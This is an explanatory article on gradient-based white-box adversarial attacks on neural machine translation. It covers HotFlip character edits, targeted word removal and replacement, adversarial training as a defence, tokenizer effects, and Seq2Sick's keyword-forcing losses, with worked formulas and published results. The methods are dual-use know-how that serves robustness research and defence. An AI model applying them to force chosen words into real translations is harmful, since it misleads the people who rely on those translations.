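# Gradient-based white-box attacks on neural machine translation

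## How gradients are used to attack a translation model

Neural machine translation uses a neural network trained on large collections of sentences paired with their translations. Such a network can fail badly on inputs that look harmless, and since about 2018 researchers have used the network's own gradients to find those inputs. With a copy of the weights, they compute how the output would respond to a change in each input word, and use this to choose which word to change. Most of the published attacks date from 2018 to 2024, so their reported results apply to translation models from those years.

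To show what one wrong word can do, attack papers cite a 2017 arrest caused by a translation error that involved no attacker. In October of that year, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker who had written "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, under a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer. Facebook's automatic translation rendered the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English (*Facebook translates 'good morning' into 'attack them', leading to arrest*, The Guardian, 2017). No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. Attackers had used bulldozers before, and the police discovered their mistake only while interrogating the man (*Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*, Magid, 2017). Facebook apologised for the error by its translation systems. It had said in August 2017 that it was moving them to neural networks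 (*Palestinian arrested by Israeli police after Facebook mistranslated his 'good morning' post*, IBTimes UK, 2017).

*On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) opens with this arrest and attributes the error to a single character: the system mistook the Arabic word for another that differs from it by one letter. That may be right, but Facebook's apology gave no cause, and readers of Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) suggested several. Swapping one letter gives "slaughter them", and dropping one gives a verb that can mean "hurt". The word the man actually wrote also has a rare dictionary sense, "to attack by morning", so the system may not have misread any letters. The case is therefore better evidence of the harm a mistranslation can do than of how the error arose. The 2018 paper remarks that "attack them"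 is a much worse translation of "good morning" than "fish bicycle" would be. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020) cites the same arrest, alongside a Google translation that turned "sad" into "happy" in a sentence about Hong Kong becoming part of China.

### The parts of a translation model

A translation model works on tokens, which may be characters, whole words or parts of words. The models attacked in *Exploring the Robustness of NMT Systems to Nonsensical Inputs* (Chaturvedi, KP and Garain, 2019) split "undiscovered" into "und", "is" and "covered". Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector of numbers that the model learns in training, and the rest of the network receives only the embeddings. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) describes one of the first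 neural translators to beat an older statistical system on a large task. That translator had a source vocabulary of 160,000 words, and each embedding had 1,000 numbers.

That system had an encoder, which turns the source sentence into an internal representation, and a decoder, which produces the translation from it one token at a time. Translation models still use this design. In 2014 both parts were recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word, and the encoder represented the whole sentence as a fixed-size vector. Most later models are Transformers, whose attention layers combine information from all the source tokens at once. The difference matters little to the attacks below, because both kinds of network are differentiable end to end.

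At each step the decoder gives every token in the output vocabulary a score, its logit. A function called softmax exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum, which yields probabilities. The probability of a whole translation $y$ of a source sentence $x$ is the product over its tokens:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t} p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token (EOS), which stands for no word and ends the translation when the decoder picks it. Software also limits the output length in case the decoder never picks EOS. For example, *LLMEffiChecker* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a PyTorch tutorial's decoding loop, which runs until EOS appears or the output reaches a configured length cap.

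Training adjusts the weights to make the correct translations in the data more probable. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability above:

$$J(x,y)=-\sum_{t}\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

If a reference translation has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss $J$ is 0.69 + 1.39, or about 2.08. If the model gave both tokens a probability of 1, the loss would be zero. Training lowers $J$ by changing the weights, whereas an attacker changes the input $x$ and keeps the weights fixed.

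The translation depends on the decoding method as well as the model's probabilities. With an output vocabulary of 80,000 words, as in the 2014 system, there are about $10^{98}$ possible sequences of twenty words. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, presents exhaustive search as an illustration rather than a practical method. Greedy decoding takes the highest-scoring token at each step and never revises earlier choices. Beam search keeps several partial translations, extends each with every possible next token, discards all but the most probable few, and returns the best complete one.

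Researchers mostly use BLEU to compare translations automatically. It scores an output from 0 to 100 (0 to 1 in some papers) by the share of its short word sequences that also occur in a reference translation, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. Sutskever and colleagues' best system scored 34.81 with a beam of twelve and 33.00 with a beam of one, which amounts to greedy decoding, so the method that needs less computation lost little. BLEU counts only exact matches, so it treats a synonym as an error. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared BLEU with human judgments on attacked sentences and found that chrF, a similar score computed on characters, agreed with those judgments significantly better. BLEU has another weakness for measuring attacks, which is that it ignores what the wrong words mean, so "attack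 them" and "fish bicycle" get the same score when the reference is "good morning".

### Why the gradient needs the weights

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model perform poorly. In images the change can be too small to see, but in text a reader notices even one altered letter. Michel and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test for attacks that aim at any bad translation, in which the edit should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the output. Without a condition like this, it is easy to count a correct translation of a damaged sentence as a failure. *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* (Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev, 2023) gives an example from its own gradient attack, which changed "Cars get many more miles to the gallon" so that it ended in "ormoneon". The Russian translation then ended in the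 word for "hormone", about what a careful human would have guessed.

A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) also includes the training data in the white-box attacker's knowledge, but the attacker does not need that data to compute gradients.

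What it does require is every layer. Write $e$ for the embedding of one source token and suppose that the network applies layers $f_1, f_2, \dots, f_K$ in turn before it arrives at a loss $L$. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to the embedding is

$$g=\nabla_e L = J_1^{\top}J_2^{\top}\cdots J_K^{\top}\,\nabla_{f_K} L$$

where $J_k$ is the matrix of derivatives of layer $k$'s output with respect to its input. For a layer that only multiplies by a weight matrix $W$, that matrix is $W$ itself. For other layers it depends on the weights and on the values that passed through the layer when the model processed this particular sentence. The computation runs backwards: the software first processes the sentence and stores the intermediate values (a forward pass), then starts from the loss and multiplies its way down to the input (a backward pass). Training uses the same procedure,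 which every deep-learning library provides. The attacker continues it one step further, down to the embeddings, and the result is the input gradient. It has one vector per source token, and each vector gives the direction in which moving that token's embedding would raise the loss fastest.

A public translation service doesn't give attackers the model access they need to compute gradients. Wallace and colleagues attacked several such services and received only translations, without probabilities or logits. Black-box attackers of other systems often estimate a gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring the change in a confidence score. These services return no score, and they accept only text, so an attacker can't adjust an embedding directly. A small shift in the logits also usually leaves the top-ranked token unchanged at every step, so the translation stays the same. Wallace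 and colleagues instead trained an imitation model on the services' outputs and took gradients from it.

Even an attacker who has the model's weights cannot differentiate through the decoder's choice of the top token. The usual solution is to fix a sequence of output tokens and differentiate the probabilities that the model gives them. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou computed their gradients with greedy decoding, because correct gradients under beam search would need a model with the beam built into its decoder, which would take more computation. They thought using the correct gradients mattered most for attacks that aim at a particular word.

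### The first-order estimate

The gradient describes infinitely small changes to an embedding, but an attacker has to make a jump by replacing one token with another. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) linked gradients to token replacement in a way that most later attacks rely on. They attacked a classifier that sorted news stories into four topics from the characters alone. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a sentence about the centenary of Soweto changed the classifier's prediction from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%.

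HotFlip represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at that character's place in the alphabet. Changing character $a$ to character $b$ means adding a vector with −1 in place $a$ and +1 in place $b$. The derivative of the loss along that vector is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

and one backward pass supplies these derivatives for every character at every position. Translation attacks usually write the same quantity with embeddings. Let $e$ be the current token's embedding, $e'$ the embedding of a candidate replacement and $g$ the input gradient at that position. A Taylor expansion of the loss around $e$ begins

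$$L(e') = L(e) + (e'-e)\cdot g + \text{terms in the square of } (e'-e) \text{ and higher}$$

The first-order estimate of the change in loss keeps only the linear term, $(e'-e)\cdot g$. It agrees with the HotFlip formula because the derivative with respect to a token's one-hot entry is the dot product of that token's embedding with $g$.

Take an embedding of only two numbers, $e = (1, 0)$, with gradient $g = (0.5, -0.2)$, and three candidate replacements.

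| Candidate $e'$ | $e'-e$ | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −0.5 − 0.2 = −0.7 |
| (−1, 0.5) | (−2, 0.5) | −1.0 − 0.1 = −1.1 |
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3 |

An attacker first tries (−1, 0.5) to lower the loss or (2, 1) to raise it. Since $e\cdot g$ is the same for every candidate at a given position, the attacker can rank them by $e'\cdot g$ alone.

A sentence of twenty words and a vocabulary of 40,000 allow about 800,000 single-word swaps, and measuring the effect of each exactly would take one forward pass per swap. The gradient-based estimate ranks them all after one forward pass, one backward pass and a matrix multiplication that, as Michel and colleagues point out, takes no more computation than computing the logits. To swap several words, the attacker makes one swap, computes a new gradient for the altered sentence and repeats.

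The approximation loses accuracy because a linear formula favors long steps, where the terms it neglects are largest. In the example, the winning candidate is also the furthest from the original token, at a distance of 2.06 against 1.41 for the other two. If the true loss also rose by 0.2 times the square of the distance moved, the real changes would be −0.3, −0.25 and +0.7, and (0, 1) would be the better choice.

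Attackers therefore use the ranking to choose candidates, then test those on the model. Wallace and colleagues ran the 50 best candidates at each position through the model and kept the token with the lowest true loss. They report that testing at least ten or so candidates was critical to strong results. For the twenty-word sentence, testing 50 per position takes 1,000 forward passes instead of 800,000. Another remedy is to consider only replacements with embeddings close to the original word's. Michel and colleagues restricted swaps to a word's ten nearest neighbours, partly to preserve meaning and partly because the linear approximation is more likely to hold over short distances.

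To test the estimate on a real translator, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou applied the best estimated character change to every word of each sentence in a German test set, then compared the predicted rise in loss with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.61, which they considered good enough for ranking edits. But they compared whole sentences, each with many edits at once, while an attacker needs to rank alternative edits within one sentence. The result is only indirect evidence that the estimate can do this. Wallace and colleagues emphasize the shortlist, which suggests that the top-ranked token is often not the best one.

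A good ranking also does not guarantee a useful attack. On the news classifier, HotFlip with beam search fooled the model on more than 90% of test stories, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong answer. On a sentiment classifier, where HotFlip replaced whole words and each replacement had to have a similar meaning and the same part of speech, it found only 41 successful examples, 2% of the sentences that the classifier had got right. Burnyshev and colleagues applied the estimate to translation from English to Russian and measured how much more the translation changed than the source had. On BLEU, with a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was 0.11 for their gradient attack and 0.20 for random typing errors and scrambled letters. They concluded that modern translation models are only slightly vulnerable. This is a serious objection to using gradients to cause general damage, since random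 noise takes less computation and does not require the model's weights. The objection does not apply to attacks with a specific goal, such as putting a chosen word into the translation, because the experiments did not include them.

### Swapping tokens or moving vectors

When the attacker ranks swaps, the input stays a sequence of real tokens throughout. In the other approach, the attacker treats the embeddings as ordinary vectors that need not match real tokens, moves them by gradient descent until the loss is low, and then converts them back to real tokens. Descent can adjust every position together and take many small steps, each short enough for the gradient to be accurate.

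Converting the optimised vectors back into tokens is difficult. Real tokens occupy only some tens of thousands of points in a space of hundreds of dimensions, and the vector that gradient descent produces is almost never one of them. The nearest real token may be far away and have a very different effect on the model. In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) tried the simplest approach on a model that summarises news text. They optimised the vectors without constraint, replaced each one with the nearest real embedding at the end, and checked whether the chosen keywords appeared in the output. The attack failed on all 100 sequences. Their own method performs this replacement, called projection, at every iteration and adds a penalty (group lasso) that keeps most words unchanged.

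Other researchers relax the choice of token instead of the embedding. Chaturvedi and colleagues put a probability distribution over the vocabulary at one position, feed the model the corresponding mixture, and adjust the probabilities for up to 1,000 steps until one word dominates. *Knowing When to Stop* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) does something similar at all positions with a sampling technique called Gumbel-softmax. Because the mixture moves towards a single word, less is lost when a real word finally replaces it. Chaturvedi and colleagues also tested HotFlip's ranking on their task, which was to replace source words without changing the translation. On an English–German Transformer, with the same rule for choosing positions, the ranking succeeded on 45.0% of sentences and the continuous method on 61.6%. The continuous method also replaced more words per sentence, but it uses far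 more computation on each word.

Either kind of search works with any differentiable loss, so an attacker can pursue a different goal by changing the loss. To change particular output words, the attacker raises the cross-entropy of a current word or lowers that of its intended replacement. To keep the output fixed while the input changes, the attacker uses the original translation as the target and accepts only source replacements that keep its cross-entropy low. To prolong the translation, the attacker lowers the EOS logit relative to the highest other logit at every decoding step, until another token has the highest logit each time and the translation continues towards the length cap.

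## Character edits that remove or replace one word

Changing a few characters in the source can replace one word of the translation and leave most of the rest unchanged. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou showed this in 2018 with a German sentence that introduces a man as a violin maker and psychotherapist. Even before the attack, their model mistranslated this description as "a wizard maker and a therapist's therapist". To turn "therapist" into "psychopath", the attack changed "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut", and the translation became "a brick maker and a psychopath".

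The translation attack extends HotFlip, which replaces, inserts or deletes a letter. It adds swaps of neighbouring letters and losses that depend on a single output word.

### Turning an edit into a vector

The attacked model's encoder reads each source word letter by letter. Convolutional filters scan short runs of letters, and their outputs combine into one vector for the word. Recurrent layers process these vectors, and the decoder writes whole English words from a vocabulary of 49,000 to 69,000, depending on the language pair. An attacker can therefore trace the gradient back to a single source letter, while the English word they want to remove or replace is one output token.

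This design is also part of the reason small edits do so much damage. A model with a fixed list of words treats every misspelling as the same unknown word, whereas character filters produce a vector for any string, and that vector may be close to an unrelated word's. In the classifier that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked with HotFlip, "loral" (from "local") was closest to "moral", and "owered" (from "lowered") was closest to "powered".

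As in HotFlip, a flip replaces one letter with another and is represented by a vector with −1 at the old letter and +1 at the new one. Its score is the derivative of the loss with respect to the new letter minus the derivative with respect to the old one. The other edits are sets of flips, which can include the empty place stored after a word, such as the underscore in "cat_".

| Edit | Result | Equivalent flips |
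|---|---|---|
| Flip a to o | cot_ | a→o |
| Insert o after c | coat | a→o, t→a, _→t |
| Delete a | ct_ _ | a→t, t→_ |
| Swap a and t | cta_ | a→t, t→a |

The score of an edit is the sum of the scores of its flips. This favours insertions near the start of long words, which shift many letters and so add many terms to the sum. HotFlip corrects for this by dividing the sum by $\sqrt{2N}$, the length of a vector made of $N$ flips. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou tried this and another normalisation and found that neither made much difference.

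The attack used an edit only if the resulting word was not in the vocabulary, which would rule out edits that produce "cot" or "coat". Without this rule, the attack could change the German "nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked), and a model that then wrote "nude" would have translated the edited word correctly.

### Aiming at one word

In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for edits that raise the loss $J(x,y)$ of the whole translation. To remove a word, the attacker keeps only that word's term of the sum,

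$$J(x,y_t)=-\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

and raises it, which makes the word less probable and ignores the rest of the sentence. To put another word $y_{t'}$ in its place, the attacker maximises $-J(x,y_{t'})$, which makes the new word more probable. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou call the removal attack "controlled" and the replacement attack "targeted". Removal might serve privacy, by making a name harder to translate, or it might delete a "not" or a "joked" and reverse the meaning.

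These losses depend on the words before the one under attack. Under beam search, a word can disappear because the search kept a different partial translation, which the gradient for one fixed sequence does not capture. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou therefore used greedy decoding both to compute gradients and to translate in the removal and replacement tests. In their later tests of trained defences, the model translated with a beam of four but the gradients still came from greedy decoding, so the attacks may have been weaker than they could have been.

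The attack uses one of three searches, depending on the difficulty of the goal:

- **One-shot search** takes one forward and one backward pass, picks the best edit for every word and applies them all at once. It ignores how the edits interact. It is fast enough to use during training, and the untargeted tests use it too.
- **Greedy search** applies the single best edit in the sentence, computes a new gradient and repeats. The removal attack uses it.
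- **Beam search** keeps five partly edited sentences at each step. The replacement attack uses it. It ranks each candidate by the true loss so far plus the estimate for the next edit. HotFlip had added up the estimates along the whole path, and the new ranking worked better.

Greedy and beam search may make a number of edits equal to up to 20% of the sentence's character count. An 80-character sentence allows up to 16 edits, which may all fall in the same word.

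An attack that turns the whole translation into gibberish also removes the chosen word, so the experiment needs a measure of how much else changed. Let $T$ be the model's original translation, $T_{adv}$ the translation after the attack, and $T_p$ the result of a perfect attack, which is $T$ with only the chosen word changed. (For a removal, $T_p$ has an unknown-word marker in its place.) The attack counts as a success if

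$$\frac{\mathrm{BLEU}(T,T_{adv})}{\mathrm{BLEU}(T,T_p)}\ge\alpha$$

for a threshold $\alpha$. The division is necessary because even a perfect attack lowers BLEU. If $T$ has ten words and a perfect attack changes the fifth, 9 of the 10 single words still match, as do 7 of the 9 pairs, 5 of the 8 triples and 3 of the 7 sequences of four. BLEU is the geometric mean of these fractions, 0.66. If the real attack also changes the last word, BLEU falls to 0.53 and the ratio is 0.80, a success at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.9.

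Taken literally, the formula would also count an unchanged translation, since its ratio is above 1, so it makes sense only for translations that no longer contain the chosen word. It also compares the new output with the model's old output rather than with a correct translation. In one removal, changing only the name "Auguste" to "Afuiguste" in the source changed "Augustine" to "Rutgers" in the translation. The rest of the translation stayed the same, including the model's earlier mistakes of writing 1931 for 1901 and France for Frankfurt.

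### Gradients against random edits

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou trained models to translate TED talks into English from French (235,000 sentence pairs), German (210,000) and Czech (122,000), and attacked about 1,100 test sentences in each language. The estimated changes in loss had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the true changes but varied less from sentence to sentence, so they are better suited to ranking edits than to predicting how much the loss will change.

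The comparison was with random edits, which need no access to the model. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, had already measured the damage these do. A similar German–English model scored 34.79 BLEU on clean text. Its score fell to 9.25 when they swapped two neighbouring letters in each word of four letters or more, to 6.40 when they replaced one letter per word with its neighbour on the keyboard, and to 1.02 when they scrambled all the letters in every word. They also collected real mistakes from Wikipedia corrections and the writing of language learners, and substituted one for each word that had a recorded mistake. This changed about 40% of the German words and lowered the score to 14.02.

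The model is so fragile that gradients add little to an untargeted attack. The table gives BLEU scores on the German test set after one-shot attacks, so lower scores mean more damage.

| Edit | Chosen by gradient | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | 4.50 | 6.87 |
| Insert | 3.91 | 4.31 |
| Delete | 5.63 | 5.73 |
| Swap | 4.94 | 4.74 |

Random swaps did slightly more damage than gradient-chosen swaps in both German and Czech (5.82 against 6.05 in Czech). Gradients helped most with flips, where the attacker chooses the new letter as well as the position. When an attack changes nearly every word, almost any edit brings the score close to zero. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou concluded that untargeted damage is the wrong test for an attack on such a brittle system. Burnyshev and colleagues' results on newer models, five years later, are consistent with this conclusion.

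The gradient is much more useful for removing a particular word. On the German model, the gradient attack removed the word with 1.9 character edits on average, against 6.5 for random edits. The figures were 1.9 against 7.7 for French and 1.5 against 5.3 for Czech. These averages exclude failed attempts and include removals that ruined the rest of the sentence, but the gradient attack also had a significantly higher success rate on the BLEU ratio, which penalises such damage. It made 1,900 queries to the German model, compared with 7,800 for the random attack, but the running times were comparable because each gradient step also needs a backward pass and a sort of the derivatives.

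The random attack is a weak baseline because it applies one of the four edits at random, without checking whether the previous edit helped. An attacker who can read the model's probabilities could try many edits and keep the best one without using a gradient. The experiment therefore shows that a guided search beats an unguided one, but it does not show how much of that advantage requires access to the weights.

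Replacing a word is harder than removing it, because the attacker has to raise one particular word above tens of thousands of others. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou made the task easier by choosing the replacement from the model's ranking of likely words. When the replacement was the second most likely word at that point, success rates were much lower than for removal, though still well above those of random edits. When it was the 100th most likely, the success rate fell by more than a factor of ten. An attacker can thus often produce a word that the model already ranks highly, but seldom an arbitrary one, so the risk depends on whether a harmful word ranks near the top.

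The harder attacks also damage the source more. To change "competition" to "throwaway", a 100th-choice word, the attack rewrote "Wettbewerb" as "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt". No German reader could recover the original from that, so it hardly counts as an error by the model under Michel and colleagues' standard, which requires the edit to preserve the meaning of the source. The attacks that remove a word are more convincing because they change only two letters each. HotFlip tested readability on news stories by asking crowd workers to sort them by topic. The workers were right 87.49% of the time on the originals and 85.71% on the attacked versions. But losing a word affects topic sorting less than it affects translation, and nobody ran the same test on the attacked German sentences.

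### Training on attacked sentences

A developer can use the same attack as a defence by training the model to translate attacked sentences correctly. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou applied a one-shot attack to every batch of training sentences, editing each word once, and trained on both the clean and attacked versions. They chose the mix of flips, insertions, deletions and swaps to match how often each occurs in real mistakes. Training took three times as long as usual.

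They compared this with training on random versions of the same edits and with Belinkov and Bisk's best recipe, a mixture of scrambled words, keyboard errors and real mistakes. They also trained a single model, which they call an ensemble, on altered sentences that came half from the gradient attack and half from scrambled words and real mistakes. The table shows BLEU on the German test set.

| Training data | Clean | Real mistakes | Keyboard errors | Scrambled words | Random edits | Gradient edits |
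|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 31.81 | 17.24 | 10.36 | 4.20 | 6.78 | 5.50 |
| Random edits | 28.27 | 20.22 | 23.84 | 6.29 | 27.35 | 10.79 |
| Gradient edits | 31.81 | 21.72 | 26.23 | 7.75 | 27.38 | 26.51 |
| Belinkov and Bisk's mixture | 29.22 | 29.78 | 27.83 | 28.88 | 10.30 | 6.14 |
| Ensemble | 31.54 | 31.11 | 23.91 | 28.95 | 26.38 | 25.06 |

Training on gradient edits raised the score under gradient attack from 5.50 to 26.51 without lowering the score on clean German text, though it lowered the clean score by 0.39 points in French and 0.91 in Czech. It also protected against random edits as well as training on random edits did, which supports the idea that training on the hardest cases covers the easier ones. That idea fails for scrambled words, where the model scored only 7.75, because training on one edit per word is poor preparation for a word with all its letters out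 of order. The ensemble closed this gap and had the best average over the six tests, 27.82 compared with 23.56 for gradient edits alone.

Models tend to withstand only the kinds of noise they were trained on. Belinkov and Bisk had also found this, as their German model trained on scrambled words scored 33.56 on scrambled words and 3.00 on keyboard errors. Researchers disagree about whether training on artificial noise helps a model handle real mistakes. Belinkov and Bisk found that it helped little, while *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports a benefit from training data that leaves 60% of the tokens clean and divides the rest equally among four kinds of random error. In the table, training on gradient edits gives an intermediate result, a gain of about 4.5 points on real mistakes, compared with more than 12 for the mixture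 that contained real mistakes.

The test favored the gradient-trained model in two ways. First, the models trained on noise faced gradient attacks on sentences that already contained their own type of noise, whereas the gradient-trained model and the ensemble started from clean sentences. The low score of 6.14 for Belinkov and Bisk's mixture therefore reflects both the noise and the attack. Second, the test used the same fast one-shot attack that had produced the training data. In the HotFlip experiments, training a news classifier on a fast attack reduced the success rate of a slower beam search only from 98.16% to 69.32% of stories. A defended translator would probably also do worse against a full search than the table suggests. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou did not repeat the removal and replacement attacks on their defended models.

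A spelling checker is the obvious alternative. In Belinkov and Bisk's tests, real spelling mistakes in German text lowered Google Translate's BLEU score from 38.7 to 18.6. Accepting the first suggestion of Google's spelling checker for each error raised the score only to 25.0, and in Czech it made the result slightly worse. Purpose-built correctors do better, but only against the kinds of edits they were designed for. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues attacked text classifiers protected by such correctors, whose design relies on assumptions such as that an attacker will not insert or delete spaces. Dropping just one of these assumptions could raise the attack's success rate from 0.96% to 98.09%.

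### Tokenizers and byte-level models

Most translation models since 2018 have taken pieces of words as input instead of letters, so the attack does not apply to them directly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem with the word "boston" in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*. Their tokenizer keeps "boston" whole but splits "bosfon" into "bo", "sf" and "on", so changing one letter replaces one token with three. The model has no input for the letter "t", so there is no derivative for changing it to "f". Their method instead splits a word into pieces in advance and uses gradients to search for a new middle piece that looks like the old one. They tested it on classification and on labelling words in a sentence, but not on translation.

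An attacker may do better without gradients on such models. Charmer, an attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, tries a test character at every position to find where the loss changes most, then tries every possible character at the best positions and keeps the most damaging one. On a news classifier, it succeeded 98.5% of the time with an average of 3.7 edits. In the same comparison, the gradient method of Liu and colleagues succeeded 86.7% of the time with 15.7 edits and took twenty times as long. Charmer needs the model's scores for each answer, which a public translation service doesn't return. But its success suggests that gradients had a large advantage in 2018 partly because the random baseline was weak.

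Newer translation systems are also much less sensitive to random errors. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) swapped neighbouring letters in an increasing share of the source words and measured the loss in COMET, a learned score of translation quality. Four systems scored between 88 and 90 on clean German–English text. From the trend, they estimated how many points each system would lose if every word had an error: 66 for a small model trained only on that language pair, 29 for Tower (a language model with 7 billion parameters), 18 for the multilingual NLLB and 4 for GPT-3.5. Size and the number of languages do not fully explain the difference, since two multilingual models of about the same size reacted very differently. The small models are the most similar to those of 2018, so the collapse to 5 BLEU points under one edit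 per word may not occur in current systems.

Character errors still degrade machine translation. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, added realistic typing errors in twelve languages to the inputs of 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Performance fell on every type of task, including translation, and translation into English declined more than translation out of it. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, trace much of the difference between models to the tokenizer. Very different models decline along nearly the same curve when whole words are missing, but they diverge with character errors because a single edit can make the tokenizer split the surrounding word differently.

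Models that read bytes avoid this problem, since a one-letter edit changes only a byte or two of their input. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, ranks the byte-level model ByT5 among the most robust, with a relative loss of 0.04 on English spelling errors. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) reports that a byte-level model answered 39.7% of questions correctly when the text was in capitals, compared with 29.6% for a token-based Llama 3.2. Byte-level models have spread slowly in translation. *Improving Language and Modality Transfer in Translation by Character-level Modeling* (2025) says this is because they are less efficient and because researchers could not confirm some of the advantages claimed in earlier work.

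A byte-level translator would again give an attacker a derivative for every character, so the 2018 method should apply to it almost unchanged. Researchers do not appear to have published such an attack in 2025 or 2026. The good results on random errors do not show whether a byte-level model would withstand one, because in 2018 the model trained on Belinkov and Bisk's mixture handled scrambled words well, scoring 28.88, and still collapsed when gradients chose the edits.

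*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of search to write harder test sentences for translation systems, combining gradients on one-hot tokens with a beam of 50. The gradients come from a separate model that predicts how difficult a text is to translate, so the method does not need the translator's weights. A further term in the loss favours grammatical text. Average translation quality over three systems and five languages fell from 0.93 to 0.82 on the xCOMET scale, compared with 0.88 when the sentences were only paraphrased. The method does not have to preserve the meaning, and in one case it turned a sentence about the Iraq Study Group's report into one about an odd old man who insulted Marta at the market.

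## Forcing chosen words into the translation with Seq2Sick

The character attack of 2018 could rarely put an arbitrary word into a translation. Cheng and colleagues released Seq2Sick the same year and published the final version in 2020. Seq2Sick replaces whole source words and lets the chosen word appear anywhere in the output. They illustrate the danger with an English sentence about a policeman who helps protesters keep an assembly in order. If the German translation had "verhaftet" (arrests) instead of "hilft" (helps), the policeman would be arresting the protesters.

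Seq2Sick can be used for a non-overlapping attack, where the output must differ from the original translation at every position, or a keyword attack, where the output must contain every word on a given list. Both use the same search and differ only in the loss.

### Losses built from logits

Let $s_1,\dots,s_M$ be the words of the original translation, and let $z_t^{(y)}$ be the logit of word $y$ at step $t$. For the output to change at step $t$, some other word must score higher than $s_t$:

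$$z_t^{(s_t)}<\max_{y\neq s_t}z_t^{(y)}$$

The left side minus the right side is positive while the original word wins and negative once it loses. An attacker could simply add up these differences and minimise the sum, but the search might then push one difference far below zero and leave others positive. Cheng and colleagues therefore stop counting each difference once it reaches a margin $-\varepsilon$, which gives a hinge loss:

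$$L_{\text{non-overlap}}=\sum_{t=1}^{M}\max\Big\{-\varepsilon,\;z_t^{(s_t)}-\max_{y\neq s_t}z_t^{(y)}\Big\}$$

If two positions have differences of 2 and −5 and $\varepsilon$ is 1, the second difference is clipped to −1 and the loss is 2 − 1 = 1. The second position contributes no gradient, so the search changes the input based only on the first, where the original word still has the highest score. A larger margin makes the new output more secure but takes more iterations.

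For a keyword $k$, the difference has the opposite sign, because the keyword has to win. It can do so anywhere in the output, so the loss takes the minimum over positions:

$$L_k=\min_{1\le t\le M}\;\max\Big\{-\varepsilon,\;\max_{y\neq k}z_t^{(y)}-z_t^{(k)}\Big\}$$

The search thus works on the position where the keyword is already closest to being the model's highest-scoring word. Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, built an attack that also chooses the easiest position, and its success rate fell sharply when they fixed the position in advance. The character attack had aimed at a fixed position, which may partly explain why it so rarely produced unlikely words.

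With several keywords, the attacker adds up their losses, and the keywords may then compete for the same place. Suppose the keywords are "Hund" (dog) and "sitzt" (sits), and their logits fall short of the highest other logit by these amounts:

| Keyword | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hund | 5.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| sitzt | 4.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

The loss is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, which looks close to success. But both minima are at position 2, and only one word can appear there. Cheng and colleagues solve this with a mask that sets the loss at a position to infinity once a keyword has the top logit there:

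$$m_t(x)=\begin{cases}+\infty&\text{if }\arg\max_{y}z_t^{(y)}\in K\\x&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$L_{\text{keywords}}=\sum_{k\in K}\min_{t}\,m_t\Big(\max\Big\{-\varepsilon,\;\max_{y\neq k}z_t^{(y)}-z_t^{(k)}\Big\}\Big)$$

Here $K$ is the set of keywords. When "Hund" occupies position 2, the best remaining position for "sitzt" is position 3.

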